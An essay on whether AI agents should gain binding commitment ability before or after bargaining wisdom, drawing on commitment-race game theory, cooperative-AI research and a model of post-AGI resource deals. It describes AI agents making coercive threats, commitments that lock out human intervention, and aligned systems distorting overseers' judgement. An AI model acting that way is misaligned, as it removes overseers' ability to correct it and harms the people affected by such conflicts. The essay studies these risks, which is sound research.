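# Whether AI agents should gain the ability to commit before or after they learn to bargain wisely

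## What commitment ability and bargaining wisdom are, and why their order might matter

An AI agent is software that acts towards a goal without step-by-step direction, and people may have such agents negotiate for them. Two abilities affect how a negotiation ends. Commitment ability is the power to bind one's own later conduct in a way that others can verify and that is hard or impossible to undo. Bargaining wisdom is a working understanding of others' values, their fairness norms, each side's position, and when not to bind oneself. An agent could gain either ability first. The order may matter because an agent that binds itself before it understands these things stays bound after it has learned better.

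In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates the worry with a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been physically able to make any credible commitment she liked. Her actual threat was empty because she would soon have wanted to breathe, and her parents could wait. With the power to bind herself, she really would have gone without air until the candy came, though she would have learned nothing about what candy is worth. Her parents would probably have given in each time, until the day they were out of earshot or had sworn not to.

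Kokotajlo adds a story about himself as an adult. When he first learned of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, which meant following the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint even after learning facts that favoured another action. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it. Neither story is evidence about machines, and a toddler is an extreme case of poor judgement. But both stories separate the ability to commit from the wisdom to use it well, which usually develop together in people.

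### What a commitment does to a bargain

A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to believe that the speaker will carry it out. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes the simplest case in its 2019 research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. If the target refuses a demand, carrying out the threat harms the threatener and gains it nothing. A rational threatener therefore drops the threat, and a rational target, who foresees this, refuses from the start. The threat becomes more credible if the threatener has visibly removed the option of backing down or attached a penalty to it. A record of carrying out past threats can also make it more credible.

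The game of Chicken shows why someone would want to remove one of their own options. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | A 0, B 0 | A −1, B 1 |
| A drives on | A 1, B −1 | A −10, B −10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each drives on with a probability of one in ten, so they crash in about one game in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. If A throws the steering wheel out of the window where B can see it, B must choose between −1 and −10, and swerves. A therefore gains by giving up the option to swerve. B can reason in the same way, so each wants to throw first, and if both throw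 at once they are certain to crash. Kokotajlo calls this pressure to bind oneself early a commitment race. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that a driver has less reason to throw away the wheel if the other cannot see it go.

Suppose A and B are bargaining over how to divide 100 units, and each gets 20 if they fail to agree. The 20 units each are the disagreement outcome, and the other 60 are the surplus from a deal. Both sides do better under any split that gives each more than 20, but these figures alone don't determine which split they should choose. If A publicly binds itself to take 75 or walk away, B gets 25 by accepting and 20 by refusing, so B accepts. If B has made the same commitment before learning of A's, the demands add up to 150 and the commitments are incompatible. Both sides get 20, the surplus is lost, and they can't repair the mistake once they notice it.

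Commitment can also help agents cooperate, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for building machines that help agents work together, stresses that the game has no hidden information. Better understanding and communication therefore do not help. A conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other player does, can help. If one player binds herself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other must choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and prefers the former. An unconditional promise to cooperate would fail because the other player would still do better by defecting.

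"I will cooperate if you do" and "I will hurt you unless you pay" have the same structure, so a device that can enforce one can enforce the other unless somebody restricts what goes into it. Human societies do restrict it. The Effective Altruism Foundation observes that legally enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible, while a blackmailer typically cannot publicly ask the law to imprison him if he fails to carry out his threat. Its agenda leaves open how society would change if everyone could commit to anything. Because courts and legislators had already filtered the commitments that contracts enforce, the good record of contracts is weaker evidence about an unrestricted ability to commit.

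### What bargaining wisdom consists of

Each part of bargaining wisdom corresponds to a way a commitment can go wrong. The simplest is a mistake about the parties' positions. Suppose that A, in the division above, believes B would get 20 without a deal, but B would actually get 30. If A makes a binding demand for 75, B is left with 25 and walks away, so A gets only 20. The demand was not especially greedy by the standard of the earlier example, and it failed because A was wrong about one number.

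Fairness norms can lead people to reject an offer even when accepting it would leave them better off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder would take any positive offer. People typically refuse unfair splits, and the Effective Altruism Foundation treats such a refusal as equivalent to carrying out a threat at one's own expense. An agent that committed to a lopsided offer without knowing this would lose the deal.

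Two agents can also fail to agree when both care about fairness. Suppose the disagreement outcome is again 20 each, and B has no use for more than 50 units, so understanding the problem now requires knowing B's values too. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. Here each gets 50, a gain of 30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. A could gain at most 60 and B only 30, so A gains 40 and B gains 20, a split of 60 to 40. If A binds itself to accept no less than 60, and B to accept no less than 50, each demands its share under a respectable theory, but the demands add up to 110 and both get 20. Kokotajlo uses the same two rules when he imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is.

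The remaining part, knowing when not to bind oneself, means judging whether one's estimate of the other side's fallback, values or norms might be wrong by enough to make a firm demand fail. This part comes closest to what psychologists mean by wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists, describes wisdom as a set of abilities for problems that are hard to solve with analytic techniques. Some are strategies for solving the problem itself, such as rules of thumb. Others are strategies for managing those strategies, including intellectual humility, seeking other people's perspectives, and recognising and integrating conflicting interests. An agent with this second set of abilities would be less likely to commit itself to 75 on a guess.

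The fit is only partial, though. Johnson and colleagues define commitment as the ability to make a credible promise, particularly one that encourages a mutually beneficial agreement, so their definition leaves out threats. They hold that people need to manage their own thinking wisely to use commitments well, but do not discuss which ability AI systems should have first. Most models of wisdom also include concern for the common good, which bargaining wisdom as defined here does not guarantee. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that knowing a target's weaknesses helps in coercing it, and a ruthless agent could understand others' values well. Such an agent would avoid mutual disaster, since that would harm it too.

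### How software could bind itself

People find it hard to bind themselves to a commitment. They rely on contracts, reputation, and feelings of shame and guilt, which, as Johnson and colleagues note, act as an internal penalty for breaking one's word. Software might commit itself much more directly. An agent that can rewrite itself could, in Kokotajlo's phrase, "just alter the code" so that it no longer has the option of backing down.

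Code that others can read allows a stronger form of commitment. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes the "program games" that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. The players therefore cooperate even in a single encounter, without a court to enforce an agreement or future dealings to discourage cheating.

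An agent might also bind itself through others. If it hands a negotiation to a sub-agent with fixed instructions, lets the counterpart audit those instructions, and keeps no power to recall the sub-agent, it is bound about as firmly as if it had rewritten its own code. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions two related tools that allow commitments without a central authority: smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out an agreement's terms, and trusted hardware.

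An agent could also change its own goals. The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed adding a surrogate goal, which the agent did not originally care about, to draw threats away from the goals it did. In the version that the Effective Altruism Foundation sketches, the surrogate is slightly easier to threaten than the real goal, so a rational threatener targets the surrogate. If the threatener carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing that it originally valued. The scheme works only if threateners believe that the agent will defend the surrogate as it would have defended the real goal, so it also relies on commitment ability, here used to limit damage.

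None of these devices is fully reliable. In the foundation's example, two robots exchange source code and then each press a button, but nothing verifies that the program's output actually moves the robot's finger. Machines also lack signals such as visible anger, which people use to judge one another's resolve. Software agents will therefore be able to commit to varying degrees, and somebody has to build ways to verify commitments as well as ways to make them binding.

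### Where the question comes from

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists commitment as one of four things that cooperation needs, alongside understanding, communication and institutions. It classifies commitments as unilateral or multilateral, and as conditional or unconditional. A party can make a unilateral commitment alone, while a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, needs the consent of several parties. These categories can overlap. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, participating American states each pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same, so their separate conditional pledges would together work like one joint agreement.

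The paper acknowledges that the capabilities that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. Its baseline hypothesis is still that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial on balance. Part of the argument is that gains in coercive skill cancel out when everybody makes them, as when both players train at chess, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. The paper grants that this holds best for coercion that only transfers wealth, and it appeals to deterrence for destructive coercion. Commitment ability looks like an awkward case for the argument, because a crash becomes more likely when both drivers in a game of chicken can throw out their steering wheels.

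Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin took this worry further at a March 2022 seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series. They warned in their abstract that the ability to commit to peaceful agreements can also help agents make coercive commitments, and that the ability to understand others makes it easier to deceive them. They urged the foundation, which funds research in this field, to focus on skills that robustly improve social welfare, an aim they called "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They described their work on defining and measuring such progress as early-stage.

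Convergence Analysis, a research group, traces the idea behind that phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His example was to promote vaccines and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the principle from technology to intellectual progress. Here, differential development means speeding up risk-reducing abilities relative to risk-increasing ones, so that protection arrives first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Back-fire Risks* illustrates this with fast cars and seat belts, where the number of road deaths depends on which comes first.

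Commitment ability and bargaining wisdom can each reduce or increase the risk of harm. For example, agents can protect themselves with a binding agreement not to attack, and an agent can use its insight into others to harm them. Whether developers can advance the beneficial cooperative abilities separately from the harmful ones is an open question, and the Cooperative AI Foundation invites research proposals on it.

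No single text seems to set out a doctrine about which of these two abilities should come first. There are four positions one can take, and they have to be pieced together from writers who mostly worked on related problems.

- Wisdom should come first, because a bad commitment outlasts the ignorance that produced it. Kokotajlo's argument points this way, though he is not certain that the problem is a big one.
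- Commitment should come first, at least for some agreements, because parties may strike a deal only while neither knows who will turn out to be the stronger or the luckier. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) supplies the reason: some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty.
- The order should depend on the kind of commitment, with devices that need everyone's consent arriving early and devices for one-sided threats arriving late or never. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asks whether multilateral mechanisms favour cooperation in this way, without settling the matter.
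- Nobody needs to arrange an order, because agents clever enough to make elaborate commitments will be clever enough to see the trap. Kokotajlo records this view as an objection to his own: "Surely they wouldn't be so stupid".

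## The case for wisdom first

An agent would do better to understand a bargain before binding itself, but Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that some capable agents will not wait. In his account, the advantage goes to agents that commit early, when they know least. If he is right, something outside the agent has to make it wait, and developers could do this by withholding the ability to commit until the agent has learned enough. This rule is an inference from Kokotajlo's argument. He does not propose it himself, but asks for more thought about preventing disastrous commitments.

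### Why an agent would bind itself too soon

The argument concerns agents that choose their actions entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its options came about, so if a bully has made handing over the lunch money the least bad option, the agent hands it over.

In Kokotajlo's terms, this makes the agent both a bully and a coward. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to a credible threat. When two such agents meet, each therefore wants to commit to its demand before the other does, like the drivers in Chicken.

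Concern for reputation often stops purely calculating agents from giving in. A child who gives up lunch money today may lose it every day, so even a purely calculating child might refuse. Kokotajlo accepts this for ordinary stakes, but he expects reputation to stop deterring agents from giving in when a single encounter matters enough. According to the folk theorem of game theory, patient players who keep meeting can settle into almost any division that gives each more than it could secure alone. An agent that commits early can therefore still steer repeated dealings towards a division it likes.

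Whether a commitment is "early" depends on what the agents have learned about each other, not on the clock. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the others along its own timeline and gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Suppose A and B will divide 100 units on Friday, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. On Monday, A studies B's source code and finds that B will bind itself on Thursday to take 60 or nothing, whatever A does. A could make the same commitment before then, but both would get nothing, so A settles for 40. B's commitment shaped A's choice even though A could have committed first.

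B would have gotten 60 even if it had never thought about A, while A lost out because it learned of B's commitment. The race to commit first therefore discourages wise bargaining. To bargain wisely, an agent has to learn about its counterpart, but an agent that responds only to consequences will yield to the commitments it discovers. It can avoid yielding by committing before it learns about them.

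Kokotajlo compares the choice of when to commit to the centipede game, in which two players take turns with a growing pot. At each turn a player either takes the larger part and ends the game, or passes. Both end up richer if they pass for a long time, but each prefers to take the larger part just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each has an incentive to commit a little sooner than the others.

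He thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where parties who may never communicate act on their predictions of one another. A party that can predict another's reasoning will see through a bluff, and it may respond to a thought as soon as it occurs. Updatelessness adds to this pressure because an agent that adopts it makes many commitments at once. No real agent can work out all the implications of game theory beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think before adopting the policy, while others may already be reacting to what it has thought so far. Kokotajlo described his claims in 2019 as vaguely stated and weakly held, but by September 2020 he had added a note ranking the problem among the most important things to think about.

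### The race in numbers

A small game shows how much agents can lose by racing to commit. A and B again divide 100 units, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Without seeing the other's choice, each must either commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the units evenly, and a flexible agent accepts what a committed one leaves. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

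| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This has the same structure as Chicken. If neither agent can claim the role of committer, the natural prediction is the mixed equilibrium, in which each commits with probability *p*.

An agent will mix between committing and staying flexible only if both give the same average payoff, which depends on the probability *p* that the other agent commits. Staying flexible yields 50 when the other is flexible and 40 when the other commits, an average of 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 50 − 10*p*. Committing yields 60 when the other is flexible and 0 when the other commits, an average of 60(1 − *p*). Setting the two averages equal gives 50*p* = 10, so *p* = 0.2. Both agents therefore commit in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of encounters, and each has an expected payoff of 48.

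A race to commit to a demand for 60 therefore leaves each side 2 units worse off on average than an even split would. If agents can instead commit to demanding 80, a flexible agent facing a committed one gets only 20. The average payoffs from staying flexible and from committing are then 50 − 30*p* and 80(1 − *p*), which are equal when *p* = 0.6. Both agents commit 36% of the time, and each gets 32 on average. In general, if the demand exceeds the even split by *x* units, with *x* no greater than 50, each agent commits with probability *x*/50 and gets 50 − *x*²/50 on average. The loss grows with the square of *x*, so tripling the excess from 10 to 30 raises the loss ninefold, from 2 units to 18.

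The larger demand is more tempting because it gains more when it works and because yielding is worse, so the agent gives up less by risking a collision. An agent should commit to 80 whenever it puts the chance that the other has committed below 60%. If each side puts that chance at 50%, committing is worth 40 on average and staying flexible is worth 35, so both commit and get nothing, even though both calculated correctly.

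Making conflict worse can, counterintuitively, leave both agents better off, because it makes collisions much rarer. If a collision leads to a fight that leaves each side with −150 instead of zero, the equilibrium probability of committing to the demand of 80 falls from 60% to 15%, the collision rate falls from 36% to about 2%, and each agent's expected payoff rises from 32 to 45.5. But this holds only if each agent correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. If both put the chance at 10%, each expects 57 from committing and 47 from staying flexible, so both commit and the fight is certain. The danger in high-stakes races comes largely from agents misjudging one another, and bargaining wisdom should reduce such mistakes.

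Such pressure could arise even among ordinary AI assistants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible "arms race" between providers, in which the assistants that commit most credibly get better outcomes for their users, potentially at other people's expense. A provider in that race would be selling the ability to commit as a feature, whether or not its assistant could judge when to use it.

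*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in. People who want to be believed therefore have a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent, which removes the person who might have noticed a mistake. Humans make harmful commitments too, and the paper's light-hearted example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some have blamed for its bankruptcy. The paper also warns that commitments triggered by a few agents in a network could set off others and do far more damage.

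### When both sides want only what is fair

The agents in the game above were greedy, but fair-minded agents can also make incompatible commitments, because reasonable rules of fairness conflict.

When B has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules disagree even if each side can fall back on 20. They disagree by more if each side gets nothing without a deal. The Nash split stays at 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives each side two-thirds of the most it could get, which is 66.7 for A and 33.3 for B.

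If A has committed to demanding 66.7 units and B to demanding 50, both get nothing. If each had adopted the other's rule, they would have demanded 50 and 33.3, and the deal would have gone through with units left over. So the danger is greatest when each side sincerely adopts the rule that favours it, and people probably often form sincere beliefs about fairness this way.

More thought may not show that either rule is wrong, because each treats B's limited appetite in a defensible way. If B could use all 100 units, both rules would give an even split. B can use only 50, which rules out outcomes where B gains more than that but leaves the even split available. The Nash solution still selects the even split, because losing options it would not have selected doesn't change its result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B less, because it depends on the most each side could gain, and B's maximum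 has halved.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these two rules with two others, one that maximises the smaller gain and one that maximises the total gain. Each of the four lacks at least one of five properties that theorists have wanted in such a rule.

Stastny and colleagues call this kind of clash normative disagreement, and they tested how it affects learning agents. In one of their test games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1, while if both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Each outcome can be defended on a reasonable principle. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives the larger minimum, and tossing a shared coin between them gives the largest product, with averages of 3 and 1.5.

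The researchers used two methods to train agents in four environments. Two had a single obvious way to cooperate, and in the other two agents could disagree about how to cooperate. They compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In the first two environments, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when both pursued the same idea of the common good, and much worse when they pursued different ones.

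In one of these environments, a grid where two players collect coins, some agents also mistook a counterpart's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. Kokotajlo imagines a war with the same structure, between two systems that define bullying differently. The test agents made no commitments, but their makers fixed their policies before they met, which had much the same effect.

Stastny and colleagues tried a simple form of bargaining wisdom as a remedy. They gave an agent a list of several acceptable ideas of the common good instead of one. When the counterpart departed from the expected play, the agent first checked whether the counterpart was following another idea on the list. If so, the agent picked a new idea at random and tried again. It punished the counterpart only if the play matched none of the ideas. These agents came close to the best achievable outcomes, and coordination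 broke down only when the two agents' lists had no idea in common.

The flexible agents were easier to exploit, because an agent willing to follow either of two fairness norms ends up following whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between cooperating robustly and resisting exploitation as fundamental. It also revives the race to commit first, because each side gains if the other is the flexible one. An agent that understands many fairness norms but lacks firmness may lose to one that understands a single norm. The experiments used small games from 2021 in which each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, so they show that normative disagreement can stop learning agents from cooperating, but not how often it would do so among the systems companies now deploy.

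### Why aligned systems could still lock in a bad bargain

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. Such a system may still make foolish commitments, even though it could ask its overseers first. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that alignment does not sufficiently address the risk of a catastrophic failure to agree, and that developers cannot safely leave the solution to the systems themselves. In their 2022 series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni explain how such a failure could happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level abilities or better.

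*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* starts from the puzzle of why rational parties would go to war when they all prefer some available alternative. Some of its answers involve hidden information or an inability to make binding promises, and better technology for disclosure and commitment may remove those causes. Incompatible commitments can arise however well agents can prove what they have committed to. Agents will sometimes have to commit before knowing what others have committed to, and each one's best choice can then be to accept only a narrow range of agreements. Clifton and his co-authors conclude that greater commitment ability could increase this risk. Even if perfecting an ability would end conflict, a partial improvement might worsen it, for example if slightly more credible threats led agents to make and carry out more of them.

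AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves, inspect one another's workings, or reflect on their own thinking well enough to anticipate trouble. If so, early systems might not be much better than people at avoiding them. An agent might also put off a slow redesign that would make it easier to trust, for fear of falling behind in the meantime.

Two things would have to go wrong for an intent-aligned system to start a fight that its overseers would reject on reflection. The system would have to lack some skill at cooperation or misread what its overseers want, and consulting them would have to fail. Consultation could fail if the system had unintentionally distorted the overseers' judgement, or if some catastrophe had left them unable to intervene. It would also come too late if the overseers had already locked in a design that could not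 resolve the problem.

Clifton and his co-authors therefore want good starting conditions for later deliberation about bargaining. They suggest a manual that tells overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage, discourage or, early on, prevent. They do not think humans must solve every hard problem of bargaining before building such systems. They concede that aligned AI assistants could do much of the research faster, and that people should put less effort now into questions that can wait. The urgent task, on this view, is to keep an early commitment from ruling out what later, better-informed deliberation would have found. This comes close to a rule of wisdom first, but they propose it as a research priority and do not set a date for giving agents the ability to commit.

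In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni, the third author of the series, took a broader view of what an agent should think through before it makes irreversible decisions. He focuses on "wisdom concepts", which affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake and raise questions whose answers nobody can clearly check against objective results. Examples include how to assign probabilities, which decision theory to follow, and how to allow for possibilities one has not thought of. A system could excel at everything its developers can test and still have attitudes to these questions that they would reject on reflection. It could not safely leave the questions to better successors, because its own attitudes would shape what the successors considered better.

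One of DiGiovanni's examples shows how a bargainer can do worse by overlooking a possibility. Alice fears a costly conflict with Bob, so she binds herself to accept any offer above 20% of what they are dividing. Bob can then offer her 21 units out of 100. Alice has never heard of AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to refuse unfair offers just often enough to make them less profitable than fair ones. If she considers an even split fair, she could accept 21 with a probability a little under 50/79, or about 63%. Bob's average from that offer would then be slightly below 50, so he would do better by offering an even split. Alice would have preferred this policy had she known of it when she committed.

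In another example, an agent tries to guard against its own ignorance by committing to do whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted, with "wisest" defined by its current way of forming beliefs. It later comes to think that this way of forming beliefs was mistaken, but the definition still binds it. DiGiovanni proposes a procedure that lets an agent keep its commitments while revising them as its understanding of good decisions improves. He adds that an agent under competitive pressure may lock in some decisions before it has worked out such a procedure.

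Wisdom first is hard to apply as a schedule. Developers could test whether an agent estimates a counterpart's fallback correctly or recognises several fairness norms, but by definition they have no comparable test for wisdom concepts. A rule that withheld commitment ability until an agent had mastered those concepts might therefore never let it commit.

### What the argument depends on

The race to commit first depends on agents giving in to commitments they learn about. Kokotajlo recalls a friend at a board game who committed to making him lose if he played a certain move. Kokotajlo did not comply, and a player known to refuse has little reason to fear such threats. But a policy of never giving in to threats is itself a commitment, and it needs a definition of a threat. Two agents that define threats differently can end up in conflict over their refusals, just as they could over their demands.

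The race also assumes that agents make crude commitments, such as "60 or nothing". More elaborate ones could reduce the harm when demands conflict. Clifton and his co-authors describe agents that agree in advance to try another round of bargaining if their demands clash, and safe Pareto improvements serve a similar purpose. But agents may gain the ability to make crude commitments first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that unilateral, unconditional commitments may be the most accessible, since an agent needs only a way to change its own incentives or options.

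The case for wisdom first also depends on the delay applying to both sides. If neither agent in the worked game can commit, each gets 50. If A's developers withhold the ability and B's do not, B commits and A is left with 40, or with 20 when the demand is 80. In the race, A's expected payoffs would have been 48 and 32 respectively. One-sided restraint prevents collisions and increases the total, but it leaves the restrained party worse off, so a developer acting alone has a reason to abandon the policy.

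Understanding alone would not end the race either. The players in the worked game know every payoff and still collide 4% or 36% of the time. Withholding commitment ability helps because an agent that cannot bind itself gains nothing by staying ignorant, so it can study its counterpart without being punished for it. The part of bargaining wisdom the agent then needs most is knowing when not to bind itself. It would also need enough skill to choose a better kind of commitment once it can commit.

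People rarely make serious threats, rarely give in to them, and seldom fight ruinous battles over them, but Kokotajlo argues that what restrains people may not restrain machines. Software could more easily adopt devastating policies, such as punishing a single betrayal forever, and convince others that it would follow them. Some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against. Reputation might also matter less to a system if a single threat could be decisive, or if it did not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness.

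These replies are conjectures about future systems, and they support concern more than a prediction. Kokotajlo's remaining reply is based on how humans already behave. Humans make brutal threats and get into damaging fights, especially when no authority stands over them, and he wants AI systems to be less prone to both than humans are.

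## The case for commitment first

Agents that cannot commit until they learn to bargain wisely would miss some good agreements that need a binding promise early on. The case for enabling commitment first draws on separate work on agreements between great powers, the causes of war, and commitment races.

### Deals that depend on shared ignorance

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. A paper from the research organisation Forethought applies this logic to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly speed up its own improvement. One great power might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The paper argues that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing to divide those resources while neither knows which of them would win.

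In the paper's model, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both sides have logarithmic utility, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, winning is worth 4 and losing 0. If the US would win with probability *p*, racing for the advantage is worth 4*p* to the US and 4(1 − *p*) to China.

The least that each side would accept in place of the race is the guaranteed amount with the same utility. For the US this is 10^(4*p*) units, and for China it is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Subtracting both from the total gives the surplus from a deal:

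Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

At even odds, each side values the race at only 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. An even split is acceptable to both when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. When *p* is 0.99, a deal is still possible, but the US would insist on at least 91% of the total.

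The surplus should shrink on average even when one side already leads, though this is less obvious because the odds might move back towards even. Forethought assumes that both sides reason well from the same information, so neither can expect their shared estimate of *p* to move in a particular direction. If they could, they would already have adjusted it. The surplus is a concave function of *p*, since its second derivative, −16(ln 10)² × [10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))], is always negative. A move towards even odds therefore adds less than an equal move away from them subtracts. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and news is equally likely to shift it to 0.7 or 0.9. The surplus is 8,409 before the news and either 9,353 or 6,016 after it, for an average of 7,685.

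The stronger side may still prefer to wait. If the two sides split the surplus evenly whenever they sign, the US gets 5,789 units by signing now. If it waits, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble that it values at 6,091. China gets 4,211 by signing now and values waiting at only 3,759. China can therefore offer the US a larger share to sign now, and both sides would prefer any deal that gives the US between 6,091 and 6,241 units to waiting. Forethought reaches the same conclusion from the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will make any deal that benefits them both.

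Forethought does not calculate how much the pair loses from a short delay, but the model implies that the loss can be small. In this example, the pair would give up only about 151 of the 10,000 units to avoid waiting, provided they would still reach a deal after the news. They lose much more if the delay lasts until one side has won, because the winner then has no reason to share.

An agreement to divide future resources is worth little unless it binds a side that later finds it could take everything. The sides therefore need a way to commit while the outcome is still open. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could provide one, for example if each side gave some authority to AI systems designed to enforce the terms even against the party that built them. Such systems would need an early ability to commit, perhaps before anyone could confirm that they bargain wisely. This last point is inferred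 from Forethought's argument, which does not discuss which ability AI agents should gain first.

Two other kinds of deal in the paper involve private individuals. In one, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average payoff, while Bob has logarithmic utility. If Bob pays Annie 30 units in a boom and she pays him 8 otherwise, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's prospects improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5.

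In the other example, Ava and Ben each hold 50 units, and there is a 10% chance that further reflection will vindicate a moral theory under which Ava's resources would do a hundred times as much good. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is vindicated, and that Ava will give Ben 6 of hers if it isn't. This nearly doubles the good that Ava expects to do and raises Ben's average slightly, from 50 to 50.4 units. Neither would have a reason to trade once they knew the answer, so in this example moral knowledge itself would end the chance of a deal.

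### The veil of ignorance

Forethought compares its early deals with the "veil of ignorance", a philosophical thought experiment about fairness in which people choose how to arrange society without knowing what position they will hold in it. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if such people maximise expected utility, they will all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of individual utilities. John Rawls argued in 1971 that they would instead use maximin reasoning, which picks the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad.

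In Forethought's model, the two approaches agree when the odds are even. Giving each side 5,000 units produces a total utility of about 7.4, compared with 4 for the race, and gives the worse-off side as much as possible. At odds of 99 to 1, neither approach affects the outcome much. The US then knows how strong its position is, and the terms reflect that.

Forethought acknowledges that real parties would be behind only a partial veil, since they already know a good deal about themselves. The comparison also shows a drawback of learning to bargain wisely first. Bargaining wisdom includes knowing each side's position, and parties who learn which of them is stronger lose some of their reason to treat each other as equals. Learning about each other's fairness norms does not have this effect and would leave the surplus in this model unchanged.

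### What an early deal takes for granted

The model assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but they could disagree somewhat and still reach a deal, because logarithmic utility makes them very cautious. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would accept as little as 1,585 units, leaving a surplus of 6,830. If both sides were equally confident, a deal would become impossible only when each put its chance above about 92%. But if both valued every unit equally, an 80% chance would be worth about 8,000 units to each, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy them. Even with accurate beliefs, such risk-neutral parties would gain almost nothing from sharing. The model's large surplus therefore comes mostly from assuming that both sides are very averse to risk.

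The political scientist James Fearon gives an example of disagreement about the odds in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to more than one. Russia refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria despite repeated Japanese offers. Japan could not easily correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Better commitment devices would not have fixed Russia's mistake, which was a failure of bargaining wisdom.

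The philosopher Simon Goldstein expects worse disagreements between humans and AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that the two sides have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and that they may analyse the same evidence differently. He also worries that people who see AI systems as docile tools will in effect put their own chance of victory at 100%. In Forethought's model, a party that certain would accept only the full 10,000 units.

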